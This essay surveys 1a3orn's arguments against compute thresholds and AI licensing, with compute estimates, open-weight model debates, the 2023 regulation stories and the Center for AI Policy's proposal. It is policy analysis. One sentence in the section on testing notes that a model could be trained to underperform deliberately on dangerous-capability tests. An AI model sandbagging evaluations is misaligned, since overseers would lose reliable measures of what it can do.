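# 1a3orn's objections to compute thresholds and licensing for AI

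## Who 1a3orn is and how a compute threshold works

1a3orn is the pseudonym of a writer on machine learning and AI policy. They publish on a personal website, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, and LessWrong, a site where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. Since 2023 they have argued that some rules proposed to prevent an AI catastrophe could make one more likely.

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A compute threshold is a rule that applies only to models whose training took more than a stated amount of it. Governments have used such thresholds to decide which developers must report to them or test their models. Some campaigners want to go further and require a government licence for models above the threshold.

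In most of these objections, 1a3orn grants for the sake of argument that AI could cause human extinction and asks whether a given rule would reduce the danger. Many opponents of AI regulation, by contrast, think that talk of extinction is fanciful. 1a3orn made the case in short stories in July 2023 and in a dispute over a licensing proposal that August. The same issues came up again in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047.

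### 1a3orn on open-weight models

Much of the disagreement concerns open-weight models, often loosely called "open source", whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer has released one, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

In *What am I missing re open source LLMs*, dated 4 December 2023 in the EA Forum listing *Large language models*, an anonymous user asked whether open release was worse than anything a closed company could do, since one bad actor could turn a sophisticated model against everyone. 1a3orn's answer is the most concise statement of their general views.

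1a3orn held that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, mostly repackage their training data and cannot generalise far from it. For example, a model that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A. On this view, a downloadable model is a convenient, compressed form of information that people could already find. 1a3orn also pointed out that models had read hundreds of thousands of tutorials on how to be a junior software engineer and still could not replace one. 1a3orn therefore saw little reason to expect them to carry out a long plan to kill everyone, for which no tutorials exist.

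That comparison is less convincing now. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only compress what people already know. 1a3orn qualified the point about generalisation with "right now", so these developments mostly show that a premise is out of date, not that a forecast was wrong.

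1a3orn also argued that nearly everyone who uses an open-weight model will use it for good, including for defence. For each person who asks a model to destroy the world, thousands will ask how to guard against some specific harm, and models are better at such narrow questions. Encyclopedias, the internet and public education also help bad actors, but almost everyone thinks they are worth having. 1a3orn's expectation that the good majority would outweigh the bad minority rested partly on the premise that LLMs raise the minimum level of competence and don't produce new information. If models can now produce new knowledge, the analogy with encyclopedias is weaker. Having more good users than bad ones is also decisive only where defence is about as easy as attack, which may be true of software bugs and false of a contagious disease.

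The other side has put a number on the danger from disease. The LessWrong essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them behind good safeguards. Most of that comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, and the author thinks open release would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires a bigger increase or a deadlier pandemic. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many minimally competent bioterrorists there are.

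1a3orn had set out what evidence would bear on a claim like this in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay of late 2023. They followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, which had argued that some models are too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn applied two tests:

- *Substitution*: does the model supply information that people could not easily get from textbooks, videos or the internet?
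- *Blocker*: is missing information actually what stops people from making such weapons? With atomic bombs the main obstacle is probably refined uranium, so it makes more sense to control uranium than to censor physics books.

According to 1a3orn, none of the citations passed. The best were statements from Anthropic, an AI company, that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor relative to internet access alone. Anthropic thought this effect was small at the time but growing. 1a3orn counted this as more than zero evidence, but objected that Anthropic had published its conclusion without the data, so outsiders couldn't check the size of the effect or what the comparison had been. The two tests have lasted better than the claims about what models can do, because the same questions still apply when better models change the answers.

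In technical arguments too, 1a3orn tends to treat a claim as empty until somebody says what would count against it. When others called the thinking of language models "deeply alien", 1a3orn asked, in *All of 1a3orn's Comments + Replies*, what the world would look like if it were not, and what different predictions followed. Oliver Habryka, who had defended the description, replied with a list of possible experiments, such as testing whether a model's strengths and weaknesses across tasks match a person's.

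In the last part of the EA Forum answer, 1a3orn wrote that banning open-weight models "is not risk-free". The more powerful one thinks the models are, 1a3orn argued, the more oppressive an effective ban must be, and the harder people will fight over who controls the body that enforces it. And if most of the danger comes from well-resourced actors, who could get a model by other means, a ban would do little to stop them while taking a means of defence away from everyone else. Neither argument requires models to be weak. The progress that undercut 1a3orn's opening argument even strengthens the one about power struggles. But the second argument assumes that most of the danger comes from well-resourced actors, which conflicts with the estimate about amateur bioterrorists.

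1a3orn also suspected that the institutions funding AI policy work leaned one way. In the essay on biological risk, 1a3orn complained that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, had paid for most of the bad papers the essay examined. When Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) took questions about a hiring round there in *AMA*, 1a3orn asked whether the AI policy team would consider someone who disagreed with the strong restrictions on open-source AI that its grantees had advocated. The head of the team's grantmaking, posting as lukeprog, said that in general it would, since the people it funds contradict one another. He added that someone might not be a good fit if they rejected the overall approach and could not argue very persuasively that another would reduce existential risk more.

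The wider argument continues. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports an open letter from some of Silicon Valley's biggest companies in favour of open-weight AI, and describes the choice as between AI that users truly own and AI that somebody can still keep from criminals.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or addition. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, a rate that is easy to confuse with this total.

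For a language model, two numbers give a good estimate. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a short piece of text, on average somewhat less than an English word. The rule of thumb is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two are used to make the prediction, when the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count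 only the active ones.

Two open-weight models from Meta show how it works. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is about 45 times the first. Here is how the two models stand against three possible lines.

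| Model | Training compute | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | just below | below | below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | above | below |

The two higher thresholds come from real policy. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting requirement at 10^26 FLOP, and SB 1047 used the same figure. That is roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

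Llama 2 70B would have fallen just under a threshold of 10^24. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and training the same number of parameters on about 2.4 trillion would have put it over. Nobody thinks those extra 400 billion tokens would have made the model dangerous. Any numerical limit is somewhat arbitrary at the edge, and how much this matters depends on what happens to a developer who exceeds it.

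Compute counts also differ in what they include. Estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge general dataset. The EU also counts other compute, including later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The difference can matter because methods applied after pre-training can improve a model substantially while using little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), estimates that current methods give a gain equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. Even a fivefold gain would make Llama 3.1 405B perform like a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, though its official count would barely change.

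### The case for thresholds

A regulator worried about dangerous models has to choose which ones to examine, ideally before anyone knows what they can do. Training compute is one of the few facts available about a model at that stage. Developers plan their computing budget in advance, so they can tell before training begins whether a rule will apply to them and prepare for it, for example by improving security. After training, an outsider can check the figure, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into an estimate of total operations.

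Compute also roughly tracks ability. As developers add compute, together with data and parameters, a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly and predictably. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of scoring answers as simply right or wrong. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* replies that right or wrong is often what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. If abilities can appear unexpectedly as models grow, the largest models are the sensible place to look for them. Developers also can't easily avoid the rule, since cutting compute generally means a weaker model.

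Cost also bears on worries about small developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. A threshold near that level leaves out academics, hobbyists and most start-ups without a written exemption. A lower threshold would not leave them out, since the number of models above 10^23 FLOP grew from two in 2017 to more than 200 by the time of the LawAI article.

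The article acknowledges that a model's abilities correspond more closely to risk than compute does, but testing directly for dangerous abilities is difficult. It is far easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. There is no standard set of tests, two competent evaluators may disagree, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the important tests deliberately. Thorough testing is also expensive and can only happen once the model exists. If every developer had to run such tests to find out whether the law applied to them, the burden would fall hardest on small developers.

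The compute threshold is meant to be a first filter. It picks out a short list of models for closer scrutiny, and tests then determine what, if anything, is wrong with them. The article acknowledges that the threshold can miss dangerous models. Researchers who repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for poisons had tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, and such specialised models can take very little compute to train. Biden's order tried to deal with this by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU lets the European Commission designate a model as risky even if it falls below the threshold.

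LawAI staff took the same view in April 2025, in comments on a draft report on AI policy for the governor of California. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) compared a threshold to a speed limit, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. They wanted the threshold paired with tests of ability, lighter duties for smaller firms and regular updates. Without updates, they expected any threshold to go out of date by default, for instance as training methods improve.

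They came closer to 1a3orn's position on open-weight models. They called current open-source systems "clearly net-positive" and suggested generally exempting them. Under their proposal, restricting these models would require showing that they materially add to a specific risk and that no milder measure would suffice. This is close to writing 1a3orn's substitution test into law. The earlier LawAI article, by contrast, suggests that open-weight models may warrant a *lower* threshold than closed ones for at least some requirements, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

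## The 2023 stories of how regulation could raise extinction risk

1a3orn's fullest early case against heavy regulation is *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of four very short stories published on LessWrong in early July 2023.

1a3orn calls the stories archetypes, which illustrate patterns more than they predict events. Some contradict each other on purpose. But if heavy AI regulation passes, 1a3orn strongly expects the dynamics of more than one story to appear. A fix for one problem may have a similar problem, so it is worth checking for one. Because the stories are mainly illustrations, a wrong detail does little to weaken the post's argument, and it is more useful to ask what conditions each mechanism depends on.

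In the comments, 1a3orn said the post used stories because LessWrong had many about AI going wrong and almost none about AI policy going wrong. As a result, 1a3orn argued, its readers had practiced imagining only the first kind of failure.

### Outdated rules

Alice works on the safety team of an AI company. A federal agency, the AI and ML Safety Administration (AMSA), must approve the company's new model before release. The agency objects that the model recognises faces slightly worse than the last version, particularly those with tattoos or heavy piercings. Alice thinks this hardly matters and worries about abilities of the model that nobody has explored properly, but Congress passed the rules before a recent technical advance and hasn't updated them. Her manager tells her that the safety team's job is to get models past the AMSA, and that he'll fire her if she works on anything else.

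In one story, Congress fixes a definition of safety in law and the technology then moves on. A company with a limited number of safety staff keeps them working on the outdated checks, because those are compulsory and everything else is optional. 1a3orn cites institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve American research on human subjects, as a real parallel. The post doesn't elaborate, but a common complaint is that these boards require too much paperwork for harmless surveys. 1a3orn adds that lawmakers are unlikely to pick the right theory of AI safety, since there are nearly as many theories as theorists.

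AI rules do go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules that pick out models by features such as training compute may do so quickly, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it.

It is less clear that the wasted effort leaves anyone in more danger. Alice has already had two months to look for dangerous abilities, and a colleague had another month, but neither found any. The manager's boss has been impatient for weeks, so without the AMSA the company would probably have released the model by now. The rule about faces is therefore delaying the release of a possibly dangerous model. Regulation has made things worse only if Alice's lost research matters more than that delay.

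Commenters on *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, a LessWrong post of the same period with a similar thesis, argued that even badly designed rules slow development and make it more expensive. The post suggests that companies might escape the delay by presenting a new and more dangerous model as a small improvement on an old one, to avoid certifying it again. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent.

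One commenter on 1a3orn's stories granted that several of them were partly true of aircraft manufacturing, but still thought substantial regulation made flying safer. 1a3orn replied that people broadly agree about what makes a flight safe, whereas some expect language models to level off and stay harmless and others expect them to kill everyone. Rules made during such a dispute may lock in the views of whoever happened to win, or ideas that everyone rejects two years later. I think this is a good reason to expect less from AI rules than from air safety rules.

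 It does not show that they would do net harm, and 1a3orn said that the post was never meant as a complete case.

Some rules also depend less on having the right theory of the danger. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, a 2026 EA Forum analysis, welcomes modest measures, although its author wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe. Protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to publish safety tests could reveal frightening behaviour whichever theory is correct. But the author concedes something close to Alice's problem: if the law makes companies follow their published safety frameworks, they may publish weak ones.

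### Rationed compute

Brian and Barbara want to run an interpretability experiment, which studies how a model works on the inside. They need government permission to use the chips, and the AMSA has refused them again without explanation, but it approves huge runs for the big AI companies and for the defence firms Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Barbara explains that officials see those firms as national assets and have dealt with them for years. The drafters also wrote the rules around the requests such firms tend to make, so they can apply by doing little more than finishing a mostly completed web form.

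Brian protests that the government created the AMSA to reduce extinction risk. Barbara answers that he is assuming the agency will pursue a goal because its makers built it for that goal, a mistake he would never make about an AI. A coalition with incompatible aims created the agency, so it has procedures instead of goals.

1a3orn's parallel is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. 1a3orn writes that, as enforced, the act has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but few similar renewable ones. This is a good example of a law working against its purpose, but a weaker example of officials preferring familiar applicants. Congress itself wrote important oil and gas exemptions into the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which looks more like a result of the industry's strength in Congress.

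For the story to come true, a regulator would have to decide case by case who may use large amounts of compute. An ordinary threshold on training would rarely affect Brian. Running a model involves only the prediction step, so the six in the training formula becomes a two. Putting a billion tokens through Llama 3.1 405B takes:

2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about 1/12,000 of a 10^25 threshold. Some interpretability methods need more compute because they train extra models, but they could use thousands of times more and still stay below the threshold. So the story is an objection to rationing chips, but a weak objection to rules that cover only the largest training runs.

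A rationing scheme could exempt safety research, but 1a3orn's warning about fixes applies. An official would have to decide what counts as safety research, and the large companies would also be good at the paperwork for this exemption.

### A ban in one country

The third story begins with a hit film in which an AI kills everyone on Earth within five seconds. In the resulting panic, the US shuts down its AI companies and bans connecting more than a handful of H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, which the US can't pressure because it needs their help against China. China, India and other countries keep developing AI and gain power relative to the US. Within one to four years AI is back where it was, but the work has spread to more countries, including those least concerned about safety. The safety research Americans did in the meantime is nearly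 useless because the systems they studied were too weak to resemble the dangerous ones.

1a3orn offers no historical parallel and says only that something like this could happen if fear drives policy. The story depends heavily on how fast other countries could replace what the US gave up. 1a3orn doesn't say whether the US would let Nvidia, an American company, sell its chips abroad. A government scared enough to close its own AI companies would probably restrict chip exports too, which would slow other countries down.

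How much export controls on chips slow AI development abroad is disputed. The EA Forum analysis says the controls have almost no downside, and that they slow foreign development and reduce competitive pressure. It dismisses the objection that they encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, because making something harder doesn't generally make it easier. That dismissal is a bit hasty. Controls can hold a country back for some years and also give it a reason to invest in replacements, so their net effect depends on when the dangerous period comes.

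Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster, gave a strong version of the objection after visiting Beijing in 2024. He described "quiet confidence" among scientists, investors and business people that American controls would not stop China from training advanced AI. Many had told him that the controls only helped Chinese companies, and he thought they had pushed the domestic chip industry to work together. 1a3orn posted this passage in a comment because they thought another writer, Gwern, had paraphrased Hsu inaccurately. They didn't say there whether they agreed with Hsu.

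Hsu was reporting a mood, but Chinese models have since done well. In July 2026 Moonshot and Alibaba launched Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8. Gryc (2026) described them as allegedly close to Anthropic's Fable 5 in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*. This doesn't show whether the controls failed, since Chinese companies might have been level or ahead without them. It does strengthen the story's case against a US-only ban, which would now gain less time than in 2023.

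The story also assumes that the ban comes long before AI is dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that a one-year pause right around the arrival of human-level AI would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If he is right, 1a3orn's imaginary ban fails partly because of its timing, and a later one might do better.

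An international agreement would deal with displacement more directly, but governments would have to control chips in many countries. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the fear that this control would extend to personal devices. Under Plan A, the proposal it discusses, nobody would lose a laptop or phone. If consumer hardware production were heading for about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, governments might cap it with tradable permits or require chips that can't train AI.

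### A licence and a monopoly

In one story, Darren used to work on open-source AI and is now unemployed. Three AI companies make more than half of everything manufactured in the US, by value. They also hand out food, keep the peace and more or less run the government. Darren blames a law that required a licence for models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. All the useful open models were over the limit. Licensed developers had to keep their models on their own servers and sell access only through an API. Everyone then had to buy from the big companies, whose profits doubled.

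1a3orn gives no real-world parallel for this one either. When a commenter asked about it, 1a3orn admitted that the story mixed the harm of banning open models with the harm of concentrating power, and set out three arguments about the ban:

- If most of the danger comes from rich companies training the largest models, removing their open competitors hands money to the most dangerous actors.
- People who can inspect and alter a model's parameters will develop better tools for understanding AI, much as programmers learn more from a debugger than from changing code until it works.
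- Open models tend to be specialised. Most are probably harmless, and some could make the world less fragile.

1a3orn called all of this disputable and said one must weigh it against the risks of open models, such as being unable to pause if AI were about to improve itself out of control. Days later, the machine learning researcher Jeremy Howard published a similar case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), arguing that strict licensing would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power.

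Several things must be true for Darren's law to produce a monopoly. The threshold must be low enough to cover useful open models, as 10^25 FLOP would cover Llama 3.1 405B. Better training methods also make models below a fixed threshold more capable over time, which would weaken the monopoly unless the regulator kept lowering the threshold. The licence must require something that open models can't provide, such as the ability to withdraw a model after release, because an open model could pass if only pre-release tests were required. Users must have no foreign models to turn to, and the licensed companies mustn't compete too hard on price.

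Even then, something other than licensing may put three companies in charge of the country. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complained that a few closed laboratories were already gathering the best models, the largest computing clusters and much of the talent, which no licensing law had caused.

In the story, the government shuts down open models in 2025, but companies were still releasing large ones in late 2026. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, in October. Mistral, a French company, released the trillion-parameter Large 4 later that month, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But the US never passed a law requiring licences based on FLOPs, so these releases don't test whether such a law would have the effects the story describes.

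The market offers some evidence for one step. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open models limit what closed companies can charge, even without winning much of the market. If so, removing them would raise prices, as Darren says. Another step is harder because an American licence wouldn't stop Chinese companies from publishing their models, so the government would also have to keep Americans from downloading or hosting them.

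### Regulatory capture

Advocates of regulation often accept that it can go wrong. Replying to Tabarrok in 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that advocates knew about regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, but "we have to try" because a world without regulation was even more likely to end badly. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, answered that he had seen little writing from them on how capture might increase extinction risk. The commenter Orpheus16 said that nearly all the AI policy people they regularly talked to had thought about this. Ngo replied that he meant papers, blog posts, talks or anything else beyond brief brainstorming. The later EA Forum analysis somewhat supports Ngo, because its section on the downsides of weak rules covers lost time, fatigue with regulation, slower progress and interference with companies' own rules, but not capture.

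Ngo also objected to the form of Kokotajlo's argument, saying that if the pessimists are wrong about AI, drastic regulation could become a main source of danger, through totalitarianism or governments that are worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but is still worth trying on a patient who will probably die without it. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely AI is to cause extinction without regulation, which 1a3orn's stories don't address.

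Kokotajlo also worried about capture. He feared a "selective pause" that would exempt the large companies that most needed to pause, and said that disillusionment over this was part of why he left OpenAI. He thought a simple pause would be harder to capture than complicated rules. But if only one country pauses, research can move abroad. His minimum proposal avoids much of this problem by requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to justify their claims about safety.

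The argument about capture resumed on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal rules for the leading AI companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on AI improving itself, and slower development at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that the plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next, and government power to block training or release. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, which is close to 1a3orn's worry about a ban in one country.

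David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models used by businesses. He also attacked a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put it at about 100 times below the leading models.

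A rough calculation supports part of this. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. At the same rate, 10^27 FLOP costs $1.4 billion. But small custom models would fall far below even the lower threshold, unless the law also counted the compute used to train the larger model that a business had adapted.

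Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October and used the same 10^25 threshold. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Sacks and Hashim could both be right, because a law can burden newcomers while barely restraining the leaders, much like the laws in 1a3orn's stories. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

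Amodei's November plan is harder to explain as self-interest. Its compulsory wait before using a new model to build the next one would hold back the leading companies most and give their rivals time to catch up. It is unclear whether a law would keep the wait, and Congress had not passed one by early December.

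## The Center for AI Policy's 2023 licensing proposal

On 28 August 2023, less than two months after 1a3orn published the story about Darren, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced a new advocacy group's draft legislation for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license advanced AI systems. In a clear emergency, the authority could also shut down frontier AI development. Developers would face strict liability for extreme harms, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care.

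Thomas Larsen, a former technical safety researcher, ran the Center. He called the aim a "stop button for AI". The Center thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that they couldn't do so unless they had already secured the computing hardware, understood the risks and prepared to shut projects down.

### The definition of frontier AI

The Center proposed requiring a licence for "frontier AI", which it defined as any model that passed the threshold on at least one of several measures.

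| Measure | Original limit |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 or 80 billion |
| Training data | 1 trillion tokens |
| Training cost | possibly $10 million |
| Score on MMLU | 70% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects, which researchers widely used in 2023 to compare language models. The parameter limit is uncertain because people arguing about it on LessWrong used different figures. Larsen referred to a "70B threshold", while a critic, Bleys, complained about academic models with more than 80 billion parameters that were much weaker than Llama 2 70B. Larsen was in a better position to know, but Bleys's complaint makes more sense if the limit was 80 billion. Bleys also treated training cost as one of the Center's measures and called $10 million reasonable, but didn't make clear whose figure that was.

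Llama 2 70B, the best open-weight model at the time, clearly counted as frontier AI on only one measure, the amount of training data. Meta had trained it on 2 trillion tokens, twice the limit. It scored 68.9% on MMLU, just under the limit, and its parameter count was at or below the limit. Meta reported using about 1.7 million chip-hours to train it, which comes to $3.4 million at $2 an hour.

The token limit would also have covered much smaller models. One commenter under the Center for AI Policy's announcement listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder, and said the proposal would affect nearly every language model of the previous six months. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has 15.5 billion parameters. By the usual formula, its training compute was 6 × (15.5 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP, about a ninth of the figure for Llama 2 70B. Token counts are a poor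 measure of how powerful a model is, because developers often train small models on a lot of text to make them good for their size and cheap to run.

Another commenter expected the limit to affect hobbyists who make image generators, and said that Stable Diffusion was already within a factor of ten of it. The comment's figures don't support that, because two billion captions of slightly under 20 tokens each make about 40 billion tokens, which is one twenty-fifth of the limit unless repeated passes through the data count. The general worry about small models was still justified.

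### Larsen's defence and concessions

A commenter asked how the Center had settled on 70% on MMLU. Larsen answered that a law needs a concrete definition, and that the Center had set the line just above Llama 2's score. He saw little use in regulating models weaker than Llama 2, because anyone could use Llama 2 instead, whereas somebody might plausibly build something dangerous on top of a stronger model. He said the line did not mark the point where models become capable of catastrophe, and that probably no existing model was capable of it. He added that the Center might raise the line if better open models came out before the law passed.

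This explains the number fairly well, but a rule based on it was fragile. Bleys pointed out that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%, and thought Llama models might pass 80% within six months. Meta's Llama 3 70B passed 80% in April 2024, about eight months later. That June, Google released Gemma 2 9B, which scored 71.3% and was small enough to run on a good laptop, so a limit meant for frontier models would have covered laptop models within a year.

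Larsen also had a strategic reason for starting early. If governments tried to halt AI progress worldwide, people could continue it by building on the best open model available. He wanted the government to be able to stop that model from getting better, so the government's authority had to begin "well before catastrophe". This is a real reason for a low threshold, and it means the effect on open-weight developers was partly intended. Larsen said he considered it dangerous to release models at the frontier of the time.

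Under pressure, he dropped the token limit, promised to exempt existing open models, and planned a system of tiers in which lower-tier developers would only have to report what they were doing. A fast track would exempt models that technically met the definition but were clearly harmless. He argued that the authority could examine any model that met the definition but would restrict far fewer.

The Center for AI Policy had also claimed its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. One critic called this "simply a lie". Larsen changed the wording to say that the law would currently regulate only a few laboratories "and people working with their models", and noted that most AI work involves small systems such as image classifiers and weather forecasting. A commenter credited him for the change but thought it still hid the scale of the effect. People had downloaded the most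 popular Llama 2 weights more than 500,000 times.

Another commenter, Zach, suspected that the Center hadn't thought much about its criteria and would improve them. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, replied that this would be damning in a different way, because careful thought about policy was the organisation's whole job. The speed of the corrections supports Zach's reading and suggests that the Center could have caught the mistakes its critics found by checking a list of recent models.

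### A nuisance or a rubber stamp

Even with better numbers, a licensing authority has to handle everything its definition covers. A commenter argued that a broad definition would bring in thousands of requests, nearly all of them irrelevant to extinction. If the authority examined each one properly, everyone would hate it and politicians would abolish it as soon as they could. If it didn't, it would become a "rubber-stamp factory". It might also do both, as the commenter thought the Food and Drug Administration did when it approved useless drugs and blocked safe and useful ones. Officials would follow procedure instead of thinking about which models were good.

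This is close to 1a3orn's story about chip permits, in which an agency has procedures instead of goals. 1a3orn took part in the discussion. A commenter defending Belrose wrote that requiring a licence from everyone who wanted to fine-tune Llama 2 would be "absurd and harmful", and credited 1a3orn and a user called gallabytes with explaining some of the reasons.

The number of applications would depend on who must apply. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results at the time, and one critic assumed that each would need a review. Most of these models are modified copies that took little extra computing to make. A law that required only the original model's developer to get a license would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt any copy that somebody had made dangerous.

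The fast track helps too, if a quick check is accurate enough. Suppose one of those 3,276 models is dangerous, and a quick test always catches it but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Officials would then have about 164 false alarms to examine alongside the real case, which an agency could manage. But the test might not always work, and if it misses the dangerous model, the fast track is the rubber stamp the commenter predicted. So the argument is a better reason to keep the definition narrow and the tests good than to have no licensing at all.

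gallabytes was more worried about what would happen inside the authority. Its rules would be at least six months out of date in a national emergency with everyone watching, and years or decades out of date otherwise. If it approved safety techniques as slowly as regulators approve medical ones, catastrophe would become much more likely just when transformative AI arrived. Someone objected that no regulator would plausibly ban a safety technique. gallabytes answered that it wouldn't need to: when every training run above a certain size requires approval, the law bans everything at that size by default, safety experiments included.

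The objector accepted a different example: language models may be among the safest ways to build AI agents, and government restrictions on them might push developers toward more dangerous designs, much as environmental campaigners held back nuclear power. But the proposal would probably have covered those designs too. There was less opposition to a stop button that the government rarely used, even from a commenter who feared that frequent use would make developers avoid new techniques.

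One commenter expected OpenAI and other rich companies to ignore the licensing requirement and pay the fines, while small developers stopped work and waited for permission. That depends on the penalty, and an authority able to close a data centre would not have to rely on fines. Commenters also disagreed about whether the American constitution allows such a law. Some cited drug and weapons regulation as precedents, while another thought licensing models would amount to censoring speech in advance.

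### The argument about motives

One commenter thought the whole discussion was slightly off. The critics' points seemed right and important, the commenter wrote, but most of the critics didn't believe in AI doom to begin with, so the points were probably not their "primary cruxes", the beliefs that would change their minds if proved false. Supporters of regulation had the opposite incentive, to play down the costs. The commenter thought that even in fairly optimistic worlds, stopping runaway AI would require a powerful tool that would feel dystopian for most technologies but not for nuclear or biological weapons, and that anyone who disliked a regulator should offer another idea that would work.

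Someone replied bluntly that a bad policy is bad no matter who points it out or what else that person believes. The first commenter, who had already said much the same, agreed.

A longer and more bitter answer gave the other side's view of the conflict. LessWrong had long included people who put the chance of AI doom at around 0.1% and still thought it worth working on, and others who just found intelligence interesting. In this view, people with short timelines and high estimates of doom were now pushing for laws that would destroy things the others valued, and they rarely mentioned side effects except to minimise them. A reader who expected doom replied that they cared about saying what they believed, not about holding the coalition together. They added that most of the community's public and political work had been harmful anyway, for example by giving AI companies power and legitimacy.

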